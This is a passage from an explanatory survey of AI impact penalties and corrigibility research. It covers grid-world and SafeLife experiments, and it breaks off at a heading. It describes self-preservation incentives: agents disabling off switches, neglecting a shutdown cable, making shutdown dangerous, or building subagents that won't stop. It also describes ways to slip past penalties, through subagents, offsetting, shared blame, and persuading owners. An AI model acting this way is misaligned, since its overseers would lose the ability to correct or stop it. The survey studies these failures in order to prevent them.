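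Without randomness, the future-tasks method also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. In the one-vase room with γ at 0.9, and leaving out β and *D*, the average of *V*ᵢ is 0.9025 while the vase is whole and 0.4275 after the robot breaks it. The difference is 0.475, the same penalty that relative reachability gave. In this case, the future-tasks method adds a reason for the penalty and a proof about interference.

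It also inherits a weakness, because the extra reward gives the agent no reason to accept being switched off. When people are about to switch the agent off, the second agent does nothing, so it is off and can't do any future task. The real agent then gets no extra reward whether it accepts the shutdown or avoids it.

### The cost of the calculation

Relative reachability requires computing the reachability between every pair of states. A room described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states and 1.1 trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues said in 2019 that the exact measure is impractical to compute in anything more complex than a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. The exact version of the future tasks method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

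AUP needs fewer values because it keeps one set of *Q* values for each auxiliary goal. With 30 goals and five possible actions, the settings Turner and colleagues used, the same room would need about 157 million values. That is still a lot, but the total grows in proportion to the number of states, not to its square.

In larger environments, the agent has to estimate these quantities. For future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues trained a neural network that takes a starting state and a goal state and estimates reachability directly. It learned from small random samples of the states the agent had visited.

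Estimation errors are a particular problem for these measures because the penalty is the difference between two numbers that may both be large. In the earlier shutdown example, each step of running was worth 1 and staying switched on was worth 250. A 1% error in estimating the latter is 2.5, which is more than the reward for two steps. Because of such errors, the agent may incur a penalty for a harmless action or avoid one for a harmful action.

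Large worlds also raise a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. No agent can put every air molecule back where it was, so almost every exact state has a reachability near 0 from both the baseline and the current state, and the differences are near 0 whatever the agent breaks. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving partial credit for reaching a similar state. If δ is the distance between the state the agent reaches and its target, the credit is e^−δ, which is 1 for an exact match and about 0.37 for a distance of 1. The designer has to define δ, which means deciding how similar a room with a broken vase is to a room with a whole one.

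In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list three limits of the original AUP. It requires optimal *Q* values for every auxiliary goal, it has no principled way to choose β, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable. They replace the *Q* values with scores from any set of overseers, such as simple rules or smaller AI models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a conservative baseline action.

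Overman and Bayati also adjust β as the agent works. After each step, β changes by η × (ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a step with full harm raises β by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to offset one step with full harm. They show that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below α, as long as a high enough β makes the agent choose safe actions.

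This removes the need to calculate what the agent could achieve, but the penalty is only as informative as the overseers' scores. The penalty ignores the direction of each difference, so it applies even to an action that every overseer considers safer than the baseline. The guarantee also depends on observing harm and reacting to it, which suits frequent small mistakes but helps little against a mistake that the agent can make only once.

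## How impact penalties performed in trained agents

Most experiments with impact penalties date from 2019 and 2020. Researchers trained small reinforcement-learning agents from scratch, at first in grid worlds with a single possible side effect and later in a simulated world with many. These agents were far simpler than current AI systems, so the experiments mainly test whether a penalty formula that seems sensible leads to sensible behaviour once an agent has learned to maximise the penalised reward.

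### Sushi, a vase, a box and an off switch

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues combined three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) with the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines. They used four grid worlds: the sushi restaurant, the vase on a conveyor belt, the box that can get stuck in a corner, and one where the agent should let an off switch end its work early instead of disabling the switch.

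The agents used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. Each run lasted 10,000 attempts at the task, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. The agents could not see their score, which was 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad behaviour. The results table lists the baselines with which each measure passed.

| Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
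|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | all three | starting state, stepwise; inaction if undiscounted | none | starting state, inaction |
| Relative reachability, losses only | inaction, stepwise | starting state, stepwise; inaction if undiscounted | all three | starting state |
| Relative reachability, gains too | inaction, stepwise | starting state, stepwise | all three | starting state, inaction |
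| Attainable utility, losses only | inaction, stepwise | starting state, stepwise; inaction in some runs | all three | starting state |
| Attainable utility, gains too | inaction, stepwise | starting state, stepwise | all three | starting state, inaction |

They had no stepwise results for the off switch, because their way of calculating rollouts did not work in that world.

Some of these passes are weak evidence that the penalty works. With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passed the sushi test only because the agent could never return to the starting state. The penalty was therefore at its maximum whatever the agent did, and had no influence on its behavior. With undiscounted reachability, taking the vase off the belt added no penalty because the agent could put it back, so the agent had nothing to offset.

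An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those worlds were useful mainly for checking whether a penalty introduced a new fault. In the box world, the agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, which is much better evidence that these penalties help.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five similar worlds. One had a crate that could get stuck in a corner, another had a vase on a conveyor belt, and a third had an off switch. In the fourth, the agent could bump into a person pacing back and forth, and in the fifth it could stop a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 for completing the task, and the experimenters subtracted 2 from a hidden score if it caused the side effect.

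AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals and a β of 0.67. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. Turner and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time to find out which parts mattered.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
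| AUP without a model or rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Only the full version of AUP passed all five tests. The relative reachability agent also used a different baseline and ignored gains, so the results don't show that random goals work better than counting reachable states. Turner and colleagues expected the relative reachability agent to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains.

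Agents with the starting-state baseline left the off switch alone in Krakovna's experiment but disabled it in Turner's. The difference is probably due to the penalty weight, β. Turner's agent also left the switch alone when β was above 1, and Krakovna's team had chosen the best of eight β values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty.

### Boxes and coins

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks reward, which the agent receives for staying able to do whatever comes next. They reused the sushi and box worlds, used another with a vase on the shortest path, and added two puzzles based on the game Sokoban. In the puzzles, the agent collects two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in its way. It can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes against walls, where it can't retrieve them. Collected coins disappear, so the task itself requires irreversible changes.

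The table gives the average number of times per attempt that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect. The exact versions used 10 random seeds and the neural-network versions used 50.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
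| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility prevented side effects only in the vase world, where the agent could do its job without an irreversible step. In the world with coins and boxes, picking up a coin was irreversible. The agent lost the reward once it did so, and the reward no longer discouraged side effects involving the boxes.

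The future-tasks reward did not have this problem, but the version that could handle the largest puzzle was less reliable than the other. With three boxes, the network agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward. The default policy made a difference only in the sushi world, where it cut the network agent's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per attempt.

### SafeLife

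In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much richer test world. They thought agents could pass small handmade tests without learning anything general about safety.

SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three, so removing one cell can make a whole pattern collapse. The agent moves around the grid, adding or removing cells next to it. Depending on the level, it has to build patterns on blue squares or remove red cells, then leave by an exit.

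Green patterns are scattered around the level, and the agent's reward doesn't depend on them. The test measures side effects as damage to these patterns. Some levels also have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

Wainwright and Eckersley scored the damage by running each level for another 1,000 steps after the agent had finished and comparing how often each square was alive with how often it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The score increases with the number of cells out of place and how far they would have to move. Averaging over many steps matters because a random pattern never repeats exactly, so a comparison at a single moment would count every difference as damage.

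They trained agents with and without a simple penalty, which subtracted β from the reward for every cell that differed from its starting state and added it back if the cell was restored. They chose this penalty partly because it didn't require simulating what would have happened without the agent, but they did not expect it to work well in worlds where patterns move on their own. The scores are averages over 100 levels, each played 10 times. Each table entry gives the share of the task completed, followed by the damage to green patterns as a share of the possible maximum.

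| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, no spawners | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| Remove, no spawners | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.10 |
| Build, with spawners | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.07 | – |
| Remove, with spawners | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.01 | – |

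On levels without spawners, the penalty worked roughly as intended. In the building task, a β of 1 reduced damage by 40% and the share of the task completed by about an eighth. At higher values, the agents often ran out of time before finishing a level. Each score comes from a single trained agent, so the small differences between a β of 1.5 and 2 may be due to chance.

In the removal task with spawners, the penalty did harm. Without it, the score for disturbing yellow patterns was 0.09, about what chance would produce if the agent never touched them. With a β of 0.5, the score rose to 0.91. Every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agent could reduce its penalty by destroying new cells as they appeared. Wainwright and Eckersley noted that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them work. The average attempt also lengthened from 131 steps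 to 988, close to the limit of 1,000.

This is the same interference as taking the sushi off the belt, but damage to green patterns fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.23. A designer who measured only the green patterns would have concluded that the penalty made the agent safer. At a β of 1.5, the yellow score dropped back to 0.11, but only because the agent had almost stopped working.

In the navigation levels, the agent only had to reach the exit. It could walk through fragile green patterns or through chaotic yellow ones, which soon grow back. Without an impact penalty, it reached the exit 64% of the time. With a penalty weight (β) of 0.1, it reached the exit only 6.7% of the time, and damage to green patterns rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.65.

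### A single learned goal

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife. Random goals over billions of states would have taken far too long to learn, so their only auxiliary goal was the number that a compression network produced from the agent's view. Training had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images for the compression network.
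2. For the next million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could increase or maintain that number from any position.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its real task, with a penalty for changing its ability to pursue the learned goal.

They compared this agent with one that had no penalty and one with a starting-state penalty like Wainwright and Eckersley's. All three used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, and each had 18 runs per task.

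| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Starting-state penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 27.8% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, with spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

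AUP's clearest advantage was in the world with spawners, where the starting-state agent wandered erratically. In the other three worlds, nothing changed unless the agent changed it, and preserving the starting state was nearly the same as preserving the green patterns.

AUP also let the agent push crates around, because it could push them back. Turner and colleagues proved a limit on the penalty for such moves. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, the highest discounted total reward it can earn from each differs by at most (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ), for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With their discount factor γ of 0.97, a change that can be made or undone in two steps alters that total by at most 1.97, while an irreversible change can alter it by up to 33.3.

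The higher rewards were unexpected. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of a perfect agent but not of one that is still learning. They suggested that the penalty might have guided learning in a useful direction, but didn't test this. Because of the extra stages, AUP took about 8 hours of GPU time per training run instead of 6.

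The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the easier building task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as the agent without a penalty, rather than 27.8% as many. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the results depended on which levels the random generator had produced. They also evaluated the agents on the same levels used for training, usually eight. In the second set of runs, they tried more levels, up to a new one for every attempt. Side effects tended to increase, but even with its worst settings, AUP caused fewer than the agent without a penalty.

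They also could not fully explain why a single goal was enough. Using four or eight goals made the results worse, although extra goals had helped in the 2019 grid worlds. In the world with spawners, a random formula worked about as well as the compression network, removing 48% of the side effects. It did little elsewhere.

### Setting β

The robot with the box and the vase did its job safely only when β was between about 1.6 and 10. Trained agents behaved similarly. In the 2020 SafeLife experiment, the AUP agent worked with a final β of 0.1 and was more cautious at 0.5. At higher values, it stopped moving.

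A penalty weight β that works well in one world is a poor guide to the right value in another, because β also converts the penalty into the units of the task reward. Turner and colleagues showed in 2019 that if the designer multiplies the task reward by some number, β must be multiplied by the same number to keep the behaviour the same. Krakovna's agents earned 50 for a task and Turner's earned 1, so even identical penalties would have needed very different weights.

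In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best hidden score. This is a fair way to find out how well each penalty can work at its best, but a designer who could calculate that score could use it as the reward. Their 2020 method was more realistic because it required no knowledge of the side effects. They tried eight values and chose the highest at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or 90% of it for the network version.

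Outside a simulation, the order in which a designer tries values of the penalty weight β matters. If β is too high, the agent does nothing and the designer loses some time, but if it is too low, the designer may find out only when something breaks. A designer who starts low and raises β runs the agent at unsafe values before reaching a safe one. Starting high and lowering β is more cautious, because the agent should first become useful while β is still high enough to be safe.

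Lindner and colleagues point out that this can still fail if the steps are too large. If a designer lowers the robot's β from 11 to 1 in one step, the robot goes from doing nothing to breaking the vase. Halving β each time would work here, because the top of the safe range is more than six times the bottom. But if the range ran only from 9 to 10, halving β from 12 would skip it, and the designer can't know the range's width in advance.

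Some tasks may have no safe range of penalty strengths. In SafeLife's navigation levels, the smallest penalty that Wainwright and Eckersley tried (β = 0.1) already stopped most agents from reaching the exit, and it did not reduce the damage to the green patterns. A smaller β might have let the agent reach the exit more often, but these results give no reason to expect that agent to cause less damage than one without a penalty. The designer would need a different baseline or deviation measure.

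Turner and colleagues steadily raised the penalty weight β from 0.001 to 0.1 within a single training run. An agent that faces a large penalty before it has learned its task can avoid the penalty by doing nothing, and it may never learn anything else. Starting with a low penalty is harmless in a simulation, where destroying a pattern does no real damage. A robot trained this way in a real house would be clumsiest early in training, when the penalty was weakest.

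Lindner and colleagues also relate β to a limit on impact. For a given limit, there may be a β that makes the agent behave as if it were under that limit, so a designer could choose the limit and calculate β from it. A limit is easier to discuss than a weight, but only if it is in units that people understand, such as broken vases. Overman and Bayati's target rate of harm is a similar idea, though they tested it on language-model agents.

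### What the tests left out

Comparable experiments from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, especially with robots, larger worlds or several agents learning together. The 2025 paper *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adds the same kind of penalty, meant to cover only harmful changes, to an agent that imagines the results of its actions before acting. Most of what is known about these penalties in trained agents still comes from the older experiments.

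All of those experiments gave the agent a null action, meaning an option to do nothing, and in the 2019 grid worlds most agents also had a perfect model of what would follow from taking it. The one AUP agent without a model failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues noted that some environments have no null action, and that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals do not capture.

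The experimenters also knew which side effect to look for. Each grid world contained one, and SafeLife's main score covered green patterns. The scores for yellow patterns show how much a test limited to green ones could have missed.

The agents were also too weak to search for clever ways around the penalty. In most of the grid worlds, they could only move in four directions or stand still. The SafeLife navigation agent had no memory and could get caught in loops when it met an obstacle. None of them could build another machine or persuade a person to do the work. But the vase world contained one simple loophole, offsetting, and the agents found it under most of the penalties that used the inaction baseline.

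## How a capable agent can satisfy the penalty and defeat its purpose

When the small agents in the grid worlds put a rescued vase back on the belt, they were maximising the penalised reward correctly. Their designers wanted them to leave everything else alone, and wrote a formula that matched this aim in the cases they had thought of. An agent that maximises the formula looks for plans with a high reward and a low penalty, and a plan can easily have both while doing damage the formula doesn't count.

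Raising the penalty weight β doesn't help. Suppose a robot can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Reward | Measured impact | Score if β = 1 | Score if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Break the vase in a way the formula misses | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Go round the vase | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Once β is above 2, the robot avoids the damage that the penalty counts by causing damage that it misses, and no value of β makes the robot go round. Arbital makes the general point that the more an accurate penalty would restrict an AI, the more the AI gains by finding a gap in an inaccurate one. A more capable AI also considers more plans, including some that nobody thought to test.

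### Subagents

Naiff and Goel call measures such as attainable utility preservation (AUP) "indexical" because the result depends on whose abilities are measured. AUP measures only the agent's own abilities, so it leaves out those of any subagent the agent builds.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong works through an example in a grid world with two buttons. The robot earns its reward when any robot presses the blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to have the red button pressed. The red button stands for a source of power that the designers want the robot to avoid. The robot starts eight steps from the red button, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the most it could get for the auxiliary goal is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

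A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red button, and a long corridor avoids it. With the inaction baseline and a penalty on gains, taking the short corridor incurs a large penalty, because the robot could quickly reach the red button from there. The robot can assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby, program it to walk down the short corridor, and stay where it is, rather than take the long corridor as the designers would expect.

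| Situation | What the robot could attain | Penalty for gains | Penalty for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot waits at the start | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot stands next to the red button | 0.90 | 0.47β | 0 |
| An independent subagent stands there | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| An obedient subagent stands there | 0.90 | 0.47β | 0 |
| The robot gives its own legs to an independent subagent | 0 | 0 | 0.43β |

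The robot avoids the penalty for gains only if it can't command the subagent, so it has to give up some control. If the subagent obeyed a shout of "go south", the robot could have the red button pressed one step later, and the subagent's position would count as the robot's own.

The independent subagent still has one restriction. If it were going to press the red button on its way, the robot could collect the reward for pressing it just by waiting, so the penalty would rise as the subagent got closer. The robot therefore builds a subagent that walks past the button. The rule was meant to stop the robot from being able to press the button, but now it only stops the subagent from pressing it. The subagent can acquire any amount of power, provided it doesn't use that power on the auxiliary goals.

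Subagents do less to defeat a penalty on losses. In the last row of the table, the robot is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button and nothing will press it on the robot's behalf. The robot can avoid this penalty by building an obedient subagent, which preserves the ability that the penalty was protecting. Breaking a vase also counts as a loss when a subagent does it, because the robot can no longer reach any future in which the vase is whole. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine AUP's purpose much more than that of relative reachability, which counts only losses.

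AUP counts both gains and losses in ability, which makes the robot's problem harder. The robot needs a subagent that obeys well enough to replace any ability it gives away, but not well enough to add to its abilities. In the grid world, this could be a subagent that has the only pair of legs and will press the red button on command, but always takes eight steps to reach it. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but having a bank card.

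With many auxiliary goals, the subagent would have to meet many such conditions at once. Armstrong still expects a capable agent to manage this, since it would have far more actions to choose from than his robot. The agent also doesn't have to reduce the penalty to zero, because building the subagent is worthwhile as long as the penalty is lower than it would be if the agent did the job itself.

The trick also works without a second machine. If the robot makes itself unable to turn corners, it can walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it could not have reached the button from the corridor. In general, an agent can avoid the penalty for having an option by removing that option in advance while keeping everything else it gained.

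### Attempts to repair the loophole

The grid-world results above assume the inaction baseline. The stepwise baseline, in its simplest form, is weaker still. A robot that does nothing never incurs a penalty, so the robot can be penalized only while it builds the subagent. It can program the subagent to stand still for its first two turns. While the robot builds it, the quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so the robot's ability doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. The robot then does nothing forever, and the subagent can act without restriction.

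Inaction rollouts, which compare simulated futures instead of the next moment, were meant to detect delayed effects of this kind. Whether they work here depends on how the robot acts in the simulation. If the simulated robot pursues the auxiliary goal, the real robot can program the subagent to behave well in that case and act without restriction otherwise, and then stand still so that the subagent is unrestricted. If the simulated robot does nothing, as in the experiments by Turner's and Krakovna's teams, the simulation matches what really happens and this trick fails. But according to Armstrong, the stepwise baseline then amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when the robot builds the subagent, and a penalty on gains has the weakness described above.

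An obvious fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the measure. The designer then has to define what counts as a subagent and what it could have done. Armstrong's example is a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. A machine with a fixed program can't turn south either, and it is hard to say why its program should count as a choice when the boulder's momentum doesn't.

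A commenter on the post considers removing the comparison with the null action, so that the penalty depends on how well the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal, whatever made that possible. This would give the agent a reason to stop anyone nearby from becoming good at that goal, because the formula can't distinguish a helpful person from a subagent.

Turner's preferred version for very capable agents penalizes the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. Building a subagent to do the agent's job would probably be penalized, because the agent could then get the reward by waiting. But the agent might program the subagent to stand idle whenever the agent worked single-mindedly on the goal, which is how the measure assumes the agent would act.

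The same discussion includes an example about a couple whose son Carl breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on Carl's age and much else, and the commenter expected that a robust measure would need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner called responsibility a red herring and replied that simple measures already worked in complex environments. SafeLife is the best evidence for his claim, but it provides little evidence about subagents because its agents could not build them.

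### Two agents that each count their impact as zero

A penalty can also disappear when two agents share a job, which Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing. Suppose robots A and B both have orders to move the box, and either will do all the work if the other stops. Both take the short path that breaks the vase.

| | B works | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A works | vase broken | vase broken |
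| A does nothing | vase broken | vase whole |

An inaction baseline measures an agent's impact against what would have happened if that agent had done nothing. If agents A and B both act to break the same vase, each finds that the other would have broken it anyway. Both therefore count their impact as zero, although the vase would be whole if neither had acted.

In Armstrong and Levinstein's laser example, each AI concludes that its own work changes nothing because it assumes the other is off. Each of the two robots reaches the same conclusion because it correctly assumes the other is on.

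The designer could compare the result with a world in which both robots do nothing, but would first have to decide which systems to group together. The Shapley value, which Turner once suggested, would assign each robot half the penalty for the broken vase. The formula averages what each robot adds over every order in which the two could join the job. Whichever joins first adds the breakage and the other adds nothing, and each robot is first in half of the orders. This formula also needs a list of participants, and an agent could lower its share by adding more participants.

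An agent might create the situation itself. In Arbital's example, an AI builds a backup during its first task. Together they carry out the same steps the AI would have carried out alone, so the backup adds no impact. When the second task arrives, both consider themselves harmless. The AI could avoid this by considering, during the first task, how the backup would affect the second. But it would then be minimising its impact across tasks, which gives it a stake in what the later tasks are.

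### Two tasks in a row

An AI that minimises impact across tasks has an incentive to steer its programmers towards lower-impact tasks. Arbital adds that if the programmers can approve particular consequences in advance, the AI may also have an incentive to get them to approve consequences they should reject. An AI that minimises impact only within each task has neither incentive, but it ignores how its current work will affect later tasks.

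Suppose a robot has to put a crate away today. It can leave the crate in front of the left exit, which has an impact of 1, or clear a space on a shelf, which has an impact of 2. Tomorrow the owner is equally likely to ask it to stack a delivery in front of the right exit or to water the plants. Each task has an impact of 1, except that stacking the delivery has an impact of 10 if the crate is blocking the left exit, because then nobody can get out. The robot could also talk the owner into choosing the plants, which changes her plans slightly and has an impact of 0.5.

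| What the robot does today | Impact today | Expected impact tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the crate by the exit | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Puts the crate on the shelf | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaves the crate by the exit and talks the owner into choosing the plants | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

A robot that minimises its impact within each task leaves the crate by the exit and says nothing. A robot that minimises its total impact across tasks also leaves it there, but tries to influence the owner. Neither puts the crate on the shelf, although the owner would almost certainly want it there.

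The second robot would use the shelf if persuading the owner had an impact above 1, but the designer would then have to count a short conversation as a larger change than a blocked exit. This threshold would also rise with the stakes. If the delivery had an impact of 5 even with the left exit clear, persuading the owner would need an impact above 3 to deter the robot. Alternatively, the designer could build the agent so that it gains nothing by receiving one instruction instead of another.

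### Utility indifference

Most work on this idea concerns a single instruction, the order to shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Fallenstein, 2015) set out how an agent should respond to such orders. Under its informal definition, quoted in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least to report them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new agents.

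The paper discusses utility indifference, which builds on a 2010 proposal by Armstrong. When the agent is ordered to shut down, it receives compensation equal to the utility it expects without the order minus the utility it expects with it. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 for finishing its work and 0 for shutting down. The compensation is 10, so the robot expects 10 either way and has no reason to hide the shutdown button or to press it.

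The agent's expected total is the same whichever order it receives, so it plans as if the order to shut down will never come. Suppose maintaining the button's cable reduces the robot's total from 10 to 9. The reduction is the same whether or not anyone presses the button, because the robot is compensated even if it fails to shut down, so it lets the cable deteriorate. Carey and Everitt note that, for the same reason, it may build subagents that won't shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) adds that, because the compensation depends on the agent's own expectations, the agent can gain by deceiving itself into expecting a high total just before it shuts down.

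A variant from 2016, causal indifference, repairs part of this. The agent judges each plan in two imagined cases, one where the order comes and one where it doesn't, and ignores any influence it has on which case occurs. If failing to shut down scores −100, maintaining the cable scores 9 + 0 and neglecting it scores 10 − 100, so the robot maintains the cable. It also avoids building subagents that would ignore the order. But it has no incentive to keep people properly informed, for example by warning the owner that its plan will flood the kitchen.

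### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt start from the person's needs rather than the agent's goals. In their example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking might steer the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when she does.

In their notation, *H* = 0 means that the person asks the agent to shut down. *S* = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have done so. *U* is how good the outcome is for the person, with 0 as an acceptable level. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

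- Obedience: *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The agent always shuts down if the person asks. The "do" means that this must hold even if someone makes the request in circumstances where the person wouldn't normally make it.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever the information she has implies that continuing is worse for her than stopping. The agent must make sure that this is true of her.
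- Caution: 𝔼[*U*_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the person at an acceptable level.

An agent could obey every order and still avoid being shut down by making shutdown dangerous. For example, a robot could prop up a heavy shelf with its arm, so that the shelf would fall on someone if the robot stopped. An owner who noticed this would leave the robot running.

An agent that meets all three conditions is good for the person on average. If continuing is worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, which is acceptable, so continuing is acceptable too.

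The agent preserves the person's option to stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it would still do at least as well for her as shutting down after any change in her values that left her equally watchful. An agent that works out for itself when to stop doesn't guarantee this, because it may ignore her instructions and stop at the right times only as long as it correctly predicts what she wants.

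The definition allows other kinds of manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. That person wouldn't ask for a shutdown, because the agent does more good than harm. The robot that talks its owner into watering the plants could satisfy the definition in the same way.

Applying the definition directly is also difficult, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the person, and a designer who could write that down could tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximate methods instead, and propose AUP and the future-tasks reward to encourage caution. An impact penalty would then only need to keep the agent's effects small or reversible, so that stopping the agent is safe. Arbital describes a related idea, the "abortable plan", which the agent can abandon halfway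 with little overall effect. For example, an AI that painted cars with self-copying machines would give every machine a way to destroy itself quietly.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson considers updates to an agent's goal in general and treats shutdown as a special case. The method takes almost any goal and turns it into one that gives the agent no reason to resist updates sent through the proper channel. It has four steps:

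1. Work out the long-run value of each action under the original goal. Pay the agent this whole amount at once, and set its discount factor to 0, so that it doesn't care about later payments. The agent still makes the same choices, including any that protect its goal.
2. Let the agent reject updates free of charge as part of any action. It would then be wasteful to pay for some other way of blocking them.
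3. Pay for every action as if the agent had rejected updates, whether it did or not. The agent no longer gains anything by rejecting them.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

For example, suppose a job is worth 10, unplugging the off switch costs 1, and there is an even chance that the operators will stop the agent before it earns anything. If δ is 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
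|---|---|---|
| Do the job, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the job, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch and do the job, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and do the job, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

With the original goal, the agent rejects updates if it can and unplugs the switch if it can't. The transformed goal leads it to do the job, leave the switch alone and accept updates. It also has no reason to inflate its own expectations, because the designer can compensate it after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out.

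Until an update arrives, the transformation leaves the agent doing what it would have done under the original goal if it were free to refuse updates. Hudson proves this assuming that the world doesn't react differently to the agent because of its new goal, and that the original goal places no value on refusing updates for its own sake.

Ordinary behaviour stays the same, so ordinary side effects do too. Hudson acknowledges that a corrigible agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and that nothing strictly discourages it from blocking updates when it can do so without any loss to itself. If the quickest route for the box runs over the off switch's cable, the robot will damage the cable as readily as it would break a vase. The equipment for sending updates therefore needs separate protection.

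The transformation's effect on the robot with the crate depends on whether the designer treats tomorrow's request as an update to the robot's goal. If so, the transformed robot plans as if it will refuse the update, so it has no reason to influence the owner, but also no reason to keep the exit clear for the delivery. If the original goal is instead to carry out all future requests with as little impact as possible, tomorrow's request is just another fact about the world, and the transformation preserves the robot's plan to persuade the owner.

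A corrigible agent might build a subagent that isn't corrigible, either because doing so takes fewer resources or because nobody could later change the subagent's goal. To prevent this, Hudson's extension lets the agent reject updates to everything it builds, and to everything those systems build, so that an update requires the consent of the whole chain. It also penalizes building a system that isn't corrigible by more than the agent could gain from it. The transformation then makes each agent willing to consent.

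This extension assumes that the designer has a list of all the actions that create such systems. Hudson points out that the more useful these systems are, the more complete the list must be, because the agent will give up as much as it would gain to exploit a loophole in it. Armstrong's boulder example shows how hard it would be to write such a list.

### No preference between long and short runs

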